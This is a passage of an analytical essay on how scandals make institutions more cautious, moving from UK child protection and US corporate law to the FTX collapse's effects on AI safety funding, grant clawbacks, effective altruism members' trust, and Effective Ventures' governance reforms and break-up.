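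Councils' tolerance of risk "fell markedly", according to the National Audit Office's *Cafcass's response to increased demand for its services* (2010), but it may have been too high before. Cafcass's *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012) surveyed 203 of its Guardians, the experienced social workers who represent children in court, about 247 applications from November 2011. The Guardians thought that 67.1% had come at the right time, 28.8% too late and only 4.1% too early. In 85.4% of cases they saw no alternative to going to court. A similar survey of applications from November 2008 had found that 43.9% had come too late, though only about a fifth of the Guardians answered it.

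These answers suggest that councils had been too slow and that the scandal pushed them towards better decisions. But the raters were social workers who had lived through the same publicity, and nearly half of those who explained the continuing rise in applications mentioned Baby P. They also judged only the cases that reached court, and weren't asked about families whom a nervous council had investigated or threatened with proceedings.

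Macleod and colleagues, at the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), reached a similar conclusion using evidence from councils, finding no evidence of inappropriate applications. Twenty-five of the 37 directors of children's services who answered their survey said that courts were approving the same share as before. If councils had been bringing weak cases, judges should have turned more of them down. Interviewees described "defensive practice", but always in some other team, council or agency. The head of one council's legal team said that the council had not changed the level of risk it would accept, but that other boroughs had. Because interviewees attributed defensive practice to others, interviews are a poor way to find out who became more cautious.

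Each extra application made out of caution may have been right for the child concerned, but together they meant a longer wait for other children. Between November 2008 and August 2009, the number of child protection and similar cases waiting for a Cafcass adviser rose from about 250 to 1,250. By June 2010, it took around 40 working days on average to assign an adviser permanently to a care case, compared with an expected three. Councils also reported low morale and the loss of experienced staff.

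US companies became more cautious after the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and elsewhere. Congress responded to the frauds with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened internal controls, gave independent directors a larger role and made executives more liable for false accounts. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter, 2010) compared US companies with British and Canadian ones. After the law, the US companies reduced their capital and research spending relative to the others and held more cash, and their share prices became relatively less volatile.

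Most of these companies had committed no fraud, and cutting a research laboratory is an odd response to false accounts. Other differences between the countries in those years could explain the result, and some of the earlier spending may have been reckless. Still, the comparison suggests that rules against dishonesty can also discourage honest risks.

### Three movements

Social movements have opponents who gain from their scandals. In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics called the affair "Climategate" and presented phrases from the emails as proof that scientists had manipulated temperature data. British inquiries found no fraud, but they criticised the unit for being too reluctant to share data and answer requests for information.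 The unit later published nearly all of its raw temperature records.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, found that Americans' trust in climate scientists had fallen, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Opening the records answered the fair criticism, but many of those who had lost trust were probably objecting to the policies that climate science seemed to require. *Seepage*, a 2015 paper by Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and others, argued that pressure from such critics had also affected the scientists, who began to adopt their opponents' talk of a "pause" in warming. This is an interpretation of how scientists wrote, and it is hard to prove that fear of attack was the cause.

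The national organisation of ACORN, a network of American community groups that campaigned on housing and wages and registered voters, closed in 2010 after a scandal. In September 2009 conservative activists had released hidden-camera videos in which its staff appeared to advise a supposed prostitute and her companion on hiding illegal income. Within days both houses of Congress voted to cut off its federal money. Private donors left too. California's attorney general found that the activists had edited the videos misleadingly and that the staff filmed in California had committed no crimes, though some had behaved badly.

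The finding came too late to save ACORN, which also had a real failure in its past. The founder's brother had embezzled nearly $1 million around 2000, and senior staff had kept this from most of the board until 2008. That history probably left the network with fewer people willing to defend it when the attack came. Several state chapters carried on under new names, including New York Communities for Change.

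The Sierra Club, one of the largest US environmental groups, took more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010 to campaign against coal power. Most of the money came from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of Chesapeake Energy. Gas competes with coal, so the club and its donors shared a goal for a while. But the club didn't tell its members about the money, and some of them were fighting gas drilling near their homes.

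Michael Brune, who became the Sierra Club's executive director in 2010, ended the arrangement with the board's support and gave up about $30 million in further donations. *Time* magazine revealed the gifts in 2012, and the club then campaigned openly against gas as well. The club had fixed what was wrong, which was whose money it took and whom it told. It may have been able to afford this and continue its coal campaign partly because Michael Bloomberg's foundation pledged $50 million to the campaign in 2011.

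### Why blame breeds caution

A scandal can stop good projects without changing anything about them, as a simple model shows. Suppose a project has a chance p of succeeding, which would have value B, and a chance q of embarrassing whoever approved it, which would do harm C. A funder should back the project if pB is greater than qC.

As an illustration, if p = 0.1, B = 100, q = 0.05 and C = 100, the expected benefit is 10 and the expected harm from embarrassment is 5, so the project passes. If a scandal elsewhere then leads the funder to raise its estimate of q to 0.12, the expected harm rises to 12 and the project fails, though its merit is unchanged.

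The funder's new estimate of 0.12 may be right. If journalists really are more hostile, or if the scandal exposed an existing danger, refusing makes sense. Gelsinger's death was much stronger evidence about the cold virus than about Samulski's virus. But if q is still 0.05, each refusal gives up an expected gain of 5.

People who make such decisions for others have a further reason to refuse, because they bear the embarrassment while patients, clients or the public get the benefit. An official who feels only half of the benefit in the example weighs 5 against 5, and is undecided even before any scandal happens. *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?* (Clarke, Siegl and Holman, 2025) describes a similar pressure inside a British safety regulator, whose drive to protect its reputation had benefits but also a potential "dark side". It cites the official inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident,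 which concluded that Japan's regulators had not put public safety ahead of their own institutions' wellbeing.

More scrutiny hurts long shots most, because they fail most often. Suppose that only failures cause embarrassment, and that one failure in 18 reaches the newspapers. The long shot in the example fails 90% of the time, so its q is 0.05. A safe project with a 90% chance of a success worth 11 has almost the same expected benefit, 9.9, but its q is only about 0.006. If reporters cover failures 2.4 times as often, the long shot's q rises to 0.12 and the safe project's to 0.013. The long shot then fails the test, while the safe project still passes easily. A funder that practises hits-based giving, as Open Philanthropy said it did, therefore has more to lose from a rise in scrutiny than one whose grants usually work.

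The model also explains why social workers did more after Baby P while company directors did less. For a social worker, the risky project is leaving a child at home with a struggling family. The benefit is that the family stays together, and the possible embarrassment is front-page coverage of the child's death. A cautious social worker chooses whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which is sometimes going to court to have the child taken into care.

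### Four predictions

If AI safety organisations behave like the charities, sciences and movements in these studies, four things should have happened after November 2022.

Funding should have fallen, including for groups that had no part in the wrongdoing. The evidence for this spillover would be donors other than FTX withdrawing their support, since FTX's grants would have stopped anyway.

Scandals usually lead to new rules, as Gelsinger's death and Enron did, and some of those rules would have prevented the original harm. If AI safety followed this pattern, it should have added controls after its own scandals. The most relevant would be rules about where money comes from and who can challenge a powerful colleague, since those are closest to what went wrong.

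One prediction is that caution in the AI safety movement also spread to matters unrelated to the scandal, as it did when academics avoided sound papers related to a fraudulent one. This is the hardest prediction to test because few organisations announce that they rejected something good out of fear. The best evidence would be a funder that drops a subject while still calling the work valuable.

We should also expect names to have changed. ACORN's chapters and Samulski's nanoparticles suggest that a new name can protect people's work from a reputation they didn't earn. But a new name can also hide an organisation's failure to reform, so it is weak evidence of a change in risk appetite unless the grants, projects or staff change too.

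## The FTX collapse and the loss of a major funder, 2022–2023

FTX was an exchange where people bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a separate trading firm. In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them all. It had less than $1 billion in liquid assets and owed $9 billion, according to *FTX collapse*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023). He denied it, but a jury convicted him in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

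The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and their colleagues questioned the "legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

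Readers of the letter soon began asking who had known what. Much of Alameda's staff had left together in 2018 after falling out with Bankman-Fried. In the comments, a former employee described trading losses and mismanagement, and recalled telling a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail. Another former employee thought some of the accusations went too far. Someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had warned colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, but hadn't met anyone who expected large-scale fraud. People who passed on such warnings seemed afraid of retaliation and asked for confidentiality, so the warnings didn't spread far.

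Lightcone had accepted a Future Fund grant anyway, partly because this left other funders with more money for other projects. When it bought a property, it borrowed from a different funder, since a long loan would have tied it more closely to FTX. That limited its future dependence on Bankman-Fried but didn't protect the money it had already taken.

### What the fund had promised

Published totals for the Future Fund's grants differ, mainly because some omit grants by regrantors, outsiders who had their own budgets. By the end of June 2022 the fund had committed $132 million, about $100 million of it through staff decisions. By 1 September the staff's share had grown to $160 million, which Fortune (2022) reported as the fund's total. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds more than $50 million from regrantors, for a total of about $210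 million.

These are promises, and the fund often paid in instalments. One press report said $90 million had passed through the fund, though that figure may date from some months earlier. If it was still right in November, about $120 million remained unpaid.

AI accounted for only about 15% of the money. Its share was $20 million at the end of June, and by the end of August the fund's public database listed roughly $32 million for AI safety. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a New York Times total of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that was FTX's investment in Anthropic. FTX still owned the Anthropic shares when it went bankrupt, and its administrators sold them in 2024 for more than $1 billion. The other $30 million is close to the database's figure.

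The Future Fund had promised a lot of money for the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in all of 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million. The Future Fund had promised a similar amount in half a year, and many people expected it to give much more.

By the end of June 2022, regrantors had made 60 of the FTX Future Fund's 76 AI grants, many of them small ones to students and independent researchers. The fund's larger AI grants included $1.5 million for the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory, $490,000 for a student course on machine learning safety, and $250,000 towards a survey of AI researchers. Open Philanthropy was a poor substitute for someone who needed $20,000 to spend a summer on research, because its median AI safety grant was about $257,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's median grant was $25,000,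 but in 2023 it estimated its own shortfall at about $450,000 a month.

### Why money already paid became a danger

Grantees who had already received their money soon learned they might have to return it. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the law to them in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022).

The bankruptcy filing covered 134 companies in the FTX group. A Delaware court then oversaw their remaining property, known as the estate, for the benefit of their creditors. US bankruptcy law also lets an estate recover some payments that a company made before it failed, a process called clawback, and distribute them among its creditors.

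The most common kind of clawback is a preference claim, which covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing. For FTX, that meant anything paid since about 11 August 2022. An estate can also bring a fraudulent conveyance claim, alleging that the company moved money out of its creditors' reach. This covers payments from the previous two years, so it could apply to every grant the Future Fund had ever made. These claims are harder to prove and tend to target large or irregular payments, but a recipient who did nothing wrong and knew nothing of the fraud can still have to pay.

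A firm that sold FTX desks could argue that FTX got desks worth the price. Charities had a weaker defence because, as one reader commented under the counsel's post, a charity's good work wouldn't restore any financial value to FTX.

Suppose the fund had promised a researcher $200,000, paid half in September and planned to pay the rest in January. The estate could ask for the first $100,000 back, even if the researcher had already spent it on rent and salaries. For the second $100,000, the researcher might count as an unsecured creditor, with no assurance that anything would be left after others were paid.

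Some grantees didn't know whether the rules applied to them. The FTX Foundation was a collection of legal entities, and a claim was likely only if the money had come from one of the bankrupt companies.

The counsel mainly advised waiting, because the case would take years and the court would notify anyone it affected. The counsel thought the estate would probably ask for recent payments back, but according to one reader's notes from a call with other lawyers, successful claims on Future Fund grantees were very unlikely. Both could be right, since sending a demand letter costs an estate much less than suing.

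In December the estate invited recipients to return money voluntarily. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* advised grantees to consult a bankruptcy lawyer first and to return money only in exchange for a signed release from further claims. Without a release, a charity that had returned money might have to pay again.

Some grantees wanted to return the money. The Alignment Research Center said it would give back a $1.25 million grant because the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Others kept theirs while they waited. In October 2023 the estate asked the court to let it question the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, about $6.5 million it had received from FTX.

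By 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a note by Open Philanthropy's legal team on a court-ordered review. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in, but by then many people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters. Effective Ventures, the legal home of CEA and 80,000 Hours, settled separately with the estate.

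The $70 million was less than 1% of what FTX owed. For the charities, the uncertainty may have done as much damage as the repayments, because a cautious director couldn't safely spend money that a court might later demand. The smallest grantees turned out to be the least likely to have to repay, but they could not have known this in November 2022.

### How other funders reacted

Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, a category that included AI safety. The Future Fund had just closed, so for some weeks neither of the field's two main funders was making new grants as usual.

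Later in November, Open Philanthropy began taking emergency applications. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or community-building to apply. Applicants filled in a short form and attached whatever they had already sent to the Future Fund. People who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors could also apply. Open Philanthropy gave priority to urgent requests for work that was clearly good enough to fund. It said it would try to answer the rest by the applicant's deadline or within six weeks, but might take longer.

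But Open Philanthropy expected to raise its "bar", the amount of good it wanted from each dollar, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. One reason was FTX's collapse, which left the same number of projects sharing less money. Another was the fall in Meta's share price, which had shrunk Moskovitz's fortune and also came up in Open Philanthropy's Q&A on the crisis, as copied by Longterm Wiki. A funder with less money should be more selective even if it is as willing to take risks as before, so the higher bar alone doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had become more cautious.

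Open Philanthropy didn't agree to cover grantees' clawback costs, though doing so might have reassured them for less money than new grants. A commenter on the announcement gave a good reason not to. An estate might press harder against charities with a rich guarantor, just as an injured person is more likely to sue someone who has insurance.

The pause had ended by 31 January 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also increased its giving that year, and new funders entered the field. ChatGPT had appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and governments and companies were suddenly interested in AI. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. In October an industry group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced a $10 million safety fund, and in December OpenAI offered $10 million in grants.

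AI safety therefore lost its second-largest funder just as its subject was becoming widely known. The new money helped the field as a whole more than it helped the people who had lost their grants. A student with an unpaid regrant couldn't easily apply to a government taskforce, and some of the new money came from the companies that safety researchers were supposed to scrutinise.

### Who lost trust, and for how long

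The best evidence on trust comes from a December 2022 survey of effective altruism's members by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. *FTX community response survey results* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports answers from 1,312 people. Average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than people remembered it being at the start of November. Among the 951 who rated both dates, 43% gave a lower score for December and 4% a higher one.

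Among members, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that ran the movement, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. Substantial trust in its leaders was lost by 31%, and 38% were less likely to associate with the movement. More people thought the community had responded well (47%) than badly (21%). People who prioritised long-term causes such as AI were less worried on every question, so opinion of the movement within AI safety may have fallen less than these averages suggest.

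The survey probably missed people who had already left in disgust, and it relied on memory, which can be inaccurate, for the earlier ratings. When Rethink Priorities later asked some of the same people how satisfied they had been just after the collapse, they remembered 6.9 on average, though they had answered 7.4 at the time. Satisfaction did fall, however. The regular annual survey was already under way when FTX failed, and people who answered afterwards were less satisfied than those who answered before, whatever their level of involvement.

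What members did afterwards looks worse than what they told the survey. By the autumn of 2023, figures that CEA and other EA organisations published showed a sharp break at the end of 2022:

| Measure | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the EA newsletter | Gained 289 a month | Lost 153 a month |
| Donors to EA Funds, December compared with November | 36% more, on average | 6% more |
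| New pledges to give 10% of income | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |

The monthly number of donors to EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, rose year on year in every month from 2017 until December 2022, when it began to fall. By September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier.

The sums donated are harder to interpret. In the first nine months of 2023 they were 23% lower than in the same period of 2022 and 57% lower than in the same period of 2021. Donations had therefore already fallen by about 44% before FTX collapsed, perhaps because 2021 was an unusually good year for anyone holding shares or cryptocurrency.

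80,000 Hours did better. Its website traffic, newsletter sign-ups and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but its figures as a whole showed no large effect from FTX. It had a larger outreach team than other EA groups. The surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT probably helped too, which makes the damage to the wider movement harder to measure.

Large donors mostly stayed. People who raised money for Effective Ventures' projects reported in mid-2023 that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, while a few others were giving more to fill the gap. They thought fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. This evidence is informal and the fundraisers had reason to sound confident, but it fits research on charities, in which donors avoid a tainted label but stay loyal to the cause. It also suggests that AI safety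 lost far more from the end of FTX's funding than from any reluctance among its other donors.

The general public hardly noticed the scandal's link to effective altruism. A YouGov poll had suggested that about one in five Americans were familiar with the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reported that the share fell to 3% when Rethink Priorities checked whether people knew the term, and to about 1% on a stricter test. Rethink Priorities' polls between May 2022 and October 2023 showed no dramatic rise in awareness. On American campuses, only 13 of 233 students who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. But the few people who knew about both FTX and effective altruism had a much lower opinion of the movement. There were also untested reports that people who worked in policy were unusually alarmed. A national poll would miss a loss of trust among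 a few hundred officials and journalists, though their opinion mattered more to AI safety groups than the public's.

Members' trust took longer to recover than Open Philanthropy's grantmaking did. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) describes a follow-up survey of 398 members that Rethink Priorities ran between December 2023 and January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 a year earlier, and trust in Open Philanthropy and CEA had slipped a little further. By then other scandals and disputes had added to the damage. Of the people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one, and 22% named the way the movement chose its causes. In the larger annual survey in 2024, average satisfaction was 7.11, not significantly below the 7.26 of 2020, though some of the least satisfied members had presumably stopped answering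 by then.

The most lasting change was probably in how members described themselves. In the follow-up survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, and only 6% said they had permanently stopped promoting them.

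## Investigation, new rules and break-up at Effective Ventures, 2022–2026

Effective Ventures was more exposed to FTX than most charities that took its money. It had received more than $26 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022 and was counting on millions more. Two of its trustees also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Effective Ventures was also a fiscal sponsor, a charity that gives other projects a legal home, bank accounts and staff services, so a claim against it threatened every project inside it.

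Zach Robinson became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023 and has since described its reforms at length, admitting many mistakes. He was in charge of much of what he describes, so his account needs checking. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, investigated the British charity separately. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) confirms much of his account. Critics, including a trustee who resigned in protest, thought the reforms avoided the hardest question, which was what the movement's leaders had known about Bankman-Fried before FTX failed.

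### A dozen projects under one roof

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity. By November 2022 it housed eleven projects and three independent researchers. The projects included CEA, EA Funds, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Effective Ventures also included a magazine and Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that hosted conferences.

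The projects' budgets totalled more than $100 million, but neither charity had a chief executive, and volunteer trustees made the executive decisions. They worked longer hours than most charity trustees, but there were so many projects that each got little of their attention. In mid-2022 Effective Ventures had one in-house lawyer, who had just started, covered only the British side and had no full-time counterpart in the United States. It also had no policy for cases where one project took a risk that endangered the others.

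In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In practice they were spending Effective Ventures' general funds, which it hadn't assigned to any of them. The Charity Commission found that the British charity had financial policies but didn't follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

Effective Ventures (2023) said in January 2023 that the British charity was "not reliant on the FTX-related funds for its future operations". Robinson later said that Effective Ventures had been in a financial crisis at the time. Both statements could be true, because the announcement covered only the British charity, which had received less than a sixth of the FTX money. But readers could not have told from it that the organisation as a whole was in trouble.

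### New managers and new trustees

Howie Lempel became interim chief executive of the British charity in November 2022, and Robinson took the same post at the American charity two months later. Two people could now settle urgent questions that had previously needed seven. Effective Ventures also hired a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff. The boards still met twice a week for many months.

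By October 2024 every trustee from the time of the collapse had left, for different reasons. Some could do little because they had to stay out of any discussion of FTX. Others were burnt out, and one resigned over sexual misconduct. Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel had wanted to leave about a year earlier but stayed to see the charity through the crisis, according to Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*.

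Rebecca Kagan left the American board in 2023 because she disagreed with the leadership over what the board and the movement's leaders had done before and after FTX failed (*Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan, 2024). Robinson had presented the new board and staff to the Washington Post as a governance reform. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* (anonymous, 2024) objected to this, and quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, as knowing of no staff member who had lost a job over FTX. The criticism had merit, since much of the turnover was due to exhaustion and one departure was a protest against the people who stayed.

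Effective Ventures changed how it chose trustees, giving more weight to experience of running organisations and less to philosophy and familiarity with the movement. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest and list possible controversies about themselves, and the heads of its projects could object to them. But when Kagan left, the board elected Robinson, who had come from Open Philanthropy, and Eli Rose, who worked there. Effective Ventures had suffered from its closeness to one large donor and was now drawing trustees from its other large donor, though it later added some without that tie.

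Robinson also concluded that the movement undervalues professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. A colleague who had agreed with this listed the major problems Effective Ventures had faced and checked whether outside experts had helped. The experts had done better than insiders about as often as they had done worse. Experts may look worse in this comparison if managers call them in only once a problem is serious.

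### Checks on donors and colleagues

Effective Ventures began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. It became more willing to refuse donations and kept a list of people whose money it would not accept. As a result, at least one project decided not to approach a donor.

These checks probably wouldn't have caught Bankman-Fried, as Robinson acknowledges. The screening software searches existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and there were few to find before November 2022. A commenter under Kagan's post suggested asking very large donors for evidence from outside accountants. FTX had audits, but the auditors gave no opinion on its internal financial controls, and a competent forensic accountant would have been alarmed within days to find customers' money mixed with the company's own. A small charity could hardly insist if a donor refused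 such a request, but a movement expecting billions from one person could have.

The new policy also lets staff refuse donors whose character they doubt, even without evidence of a crime. That could keep out a donor like Bankman-Fried, or staff could use it to protect the charity's reputation by excluding people who are merely unpopular. Robinson says the charity leans somewhat towards caution. The list is private, so outsiders can't tell which kind of donor it excludes.

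The new rules on conflicts of interest addressed the original problem more directly. The Charity Commission found that because two trustees had roles at FTX's philanthropies, it wasn't always clear which organisation they were acting for. The charity had given trustees no training on conflicts, and it began requiring new trustees to declare them only in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The Commission found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Trustees now declare conflicts when they join, once a year and before each vote. Robinson worries a little that they stand aside too often, which deprives the board of useful opinions.

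Effective Ventures also made its whistleblowing policy easier to find, named more people to contact, and set up a way for staff to write to the boards anonymously. It rewrote its harassment policy after the misconduct case. Robinson said that Effective Ventures made its reforms without any prompting from the regulator. That was true of the reforms the Charity Commission praised, but the Commission also thought the revised safeguarding rules could be stronger still and gave the trustees formal advice in January 2024.

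Effective Ventures (2024) announced in May 2024 that the inquiry had closed and had "found no wrongdoing". The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX failed, and its head of investigations, Amy Spiller, said the charity was now on a surer footing. But the Commission also found weak controls in the years before the failure, which the announcement's headline left out. The inquiry covered only the British charity, although the American one had received most of the money.

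### What Mintz was looking for

Shortly after the collapse, Effective Ventures asked the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000.

In December 2023 Effective Ventures published one finding, that Mintz had seen no evidence that any Effective Ventures staff, trustees or project leaders knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this the next day and added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified at his trial that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

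This is good evidence that nobody at Effective Ventures was complicit, but few critics had suspected that. Critics wanted to know whether anyone had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty or discouraged people from repeating them. Mintz may have looked into this, but Effective Ventures kept the other results private, partly to protect witnesses who had spoken in confidence and partly to preserve legal privilege, the right to withhold communications with lawyers from legal opponents.

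Kagan said the investigation was narrow and mainly about Effective Ventures' legal exposure. In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger, 2024), Rob Bensinger at first described it as purely about legal risk, then decided it had probably been somewhat broader. No list of the questions Mintz asked has been published, so outsiders can't tell how broad the investigation was.

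### Paying back the money

The two charities settled with the FTX estate for $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (2023). The British charity paid $4,246,503, which leaves $22.54 million for the American one. Within weeks of the collapse, the British trustees had set aside the FTX money they still held. They also got clearance from the National Crime Agency, a form of protection for people who have to handle money that may be the proceeds of crime.

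The estate gave up its claim to a further $2.7 million or so that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. Habryka pointed out court papers in *Habryka's quick takes*, and commenters on them thought the estate's claim to this older money was much weaker. One suspected that the charity had no workable defence for the 2022 payments, though it might also have feared how a court fight would look. All the 2022 payments fell within the two years that a fraudulent conveyance claim can reach, so a court might have ordered full repayment anyway.

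By settling, Effective Ventures could promise donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. It paid with money that had come from FTX or that other donors had agreed to let it use for the settlement. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the cost. The FTX grants had mostly been for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, with about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

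### Silence on legal advice

In November 2022 Effective Ventures required its staff and trustees to get central approval for any public comment on FTX. The rule applied to every project, so it silenced many of the people who knew most about the movement's dealings with Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures eased it slightly in late December. From February 2023 staff needed approval only to discuss the charity's legal structure or its relationship with FTX, though that relationship was what outsiders most wanted to hear about. By October 2024 the rule covered only the charity's legal structure and the details and legal implications of the settlement.

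The lawyers reasoned that the estate's lawyers could use any careless statement against the charity. A wrong answer in a forum comment, for example, could have become evidence. Even a simple question, such as how much FTX money Effective Ventures had, took time to answer. Several companies had given money to two charities, which had already spent some of it, and more had been promised but not paid.

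The shared legal structure made this worse, because if CEA said something rash about FTX, the estate could use it in a claim that would also hurt projects with no interest in the subject. Legal privilege was also a problem for the two charities, which worked closely together. British law protects less of what lawyers tell their clients, while Americans are more likely to sue, so information the charities shared might be less protected in Britain and more likely to lead to a lawsuit in America.

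MacAskill tried several times to publish something, but the charity's lawyers strongly advised it not to let him. He spoke at length in April 2024, 17 months after the collapse and about seven months after Mintz finished its investigation. Robinson concedes that the policy seriously damaged the community's ability to work out what had happened. It also harmed many people connected with the charity and contributed to the loss of trust in the movement's leaders.

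He also concedes that the policy was too strict and that managers suspected this at the time. When they pressed the lawyers for reasons, the advice often turned out to be broader than the reasons justified, but they rarely had time to press. Some people at Effective Ventures believed that the first advice they got about privilege was wrong. Others stayed quiet after the rules loosened because nobody had explained the changes clearly. Kagan and another trustee had intended to explain the policy publicly, but both resigned before doing so.

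Robinson remains unsure whether the policy of silence was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits. It didn't reduce the bill for 2022, which Effective Ventures paid in full. The case for silence was strong in the first weeks, when the charity didn't know its own position, but weaker a year later. Experiments with ordinary charities suggest that donors care little who breaks the news of a fraud, though this may not apply here, since many of the people waiting to hear from MacAskill had built their careers around his advice.

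### The public inquiry that never happened

Kagan called for an inquiry by outsiders, with published results, into mistakes in the movement's relationship with FTX. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reform after the fraud came out. She supported the repayment and the decision to close Effective Ventures. Bensinger concluded that nobody was being paid to find out what the movement had got wrong.

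The anonymous critic thought it extremely unlikely that any leader knew about the fraud or should have foreseen it, but said other matters needed explaining. Before founding Alameda, Bankman-Fried had been one of 80,000 Hours' four largest donors and had given at least a tenth of the money it raised in its first six years. He had worked briefly for CEA and sat on its American board until 2019. Time magazine had reported that people warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried's honesty in 2018, but MacAskill recalled complaints about Bankman-Fried's management and appetite for risk. According to The New Yorker, someone told a private online group of the movement's leaders in July 2022 that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried, and few of them replied.

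In April 2024 Robinson told Kagan that he would reply properly when he had time. He had just become head of CEA as well and was starting a six-week break. In October he answered that he wasn't convinced an inquiry was worth the money. He argued that journalists and the courts had already uncovered a great deal, and that the people who knew more had legal and personal reasons not to cooperate. They would probably talk only if the investigator promised to blur the details, which would make the report unconvincing. He also thought sceptics wouldn't trust an investigator from inside the movement, and he doubted that an outsider would understand it.

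His doubts about cooperation were reasonable, but a former trustee of Effective Ventures, commenting under the anonymous critic's post, offered to give information to an investigator who would take responsibility for deciding what to publish. Another commenter pointed out that private inquiries usually work because somebody with power, such as an employer, insists that people cooperate. In this case, the people with that power ran the organisations that an inquiry would examine.

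An insider told Bensinger that leaders had been short of time and that many thought they already knew what had happened. Another insider doubted that studying old rumours would help prevent fraud, since no sensible bank relies on its executives hearing gossip. Habryka replied that the movement did rely on gossip, and that an inquiry showing how it had failed might persuade people to build something better. I find Habryka's argument stronger, because the new donor checks depend on existing reports of misconduct and would miss someone whom only former colleagues distrusted.

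Effective Ventures might have avoided much of the dispute by announcing in advance the questions Mintz would investigate. A commenter quoted by the anonymous critic suggested questions such as whether anyone had raised concerns about fraud and whether anyone had tried to silence them. The investigators would have answered each on a fixed scale, from ruling something out to being almost certain of it. That would have kept what witnesses said confidential, and readers could have drawn their own conclusions if the charity had refused to publish an answer.

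### Closing the sponsor

In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that all its projects would become independent within one to two years and that it would not take on new ones. Most of the projects wanted to leave. They also disagreed about risk, because some depended on publicity and openly promoted effective altruism, while others did neither and gained nothing from the attention. A charity with a lot of money and many activities was also an attractive target for lawsuits.

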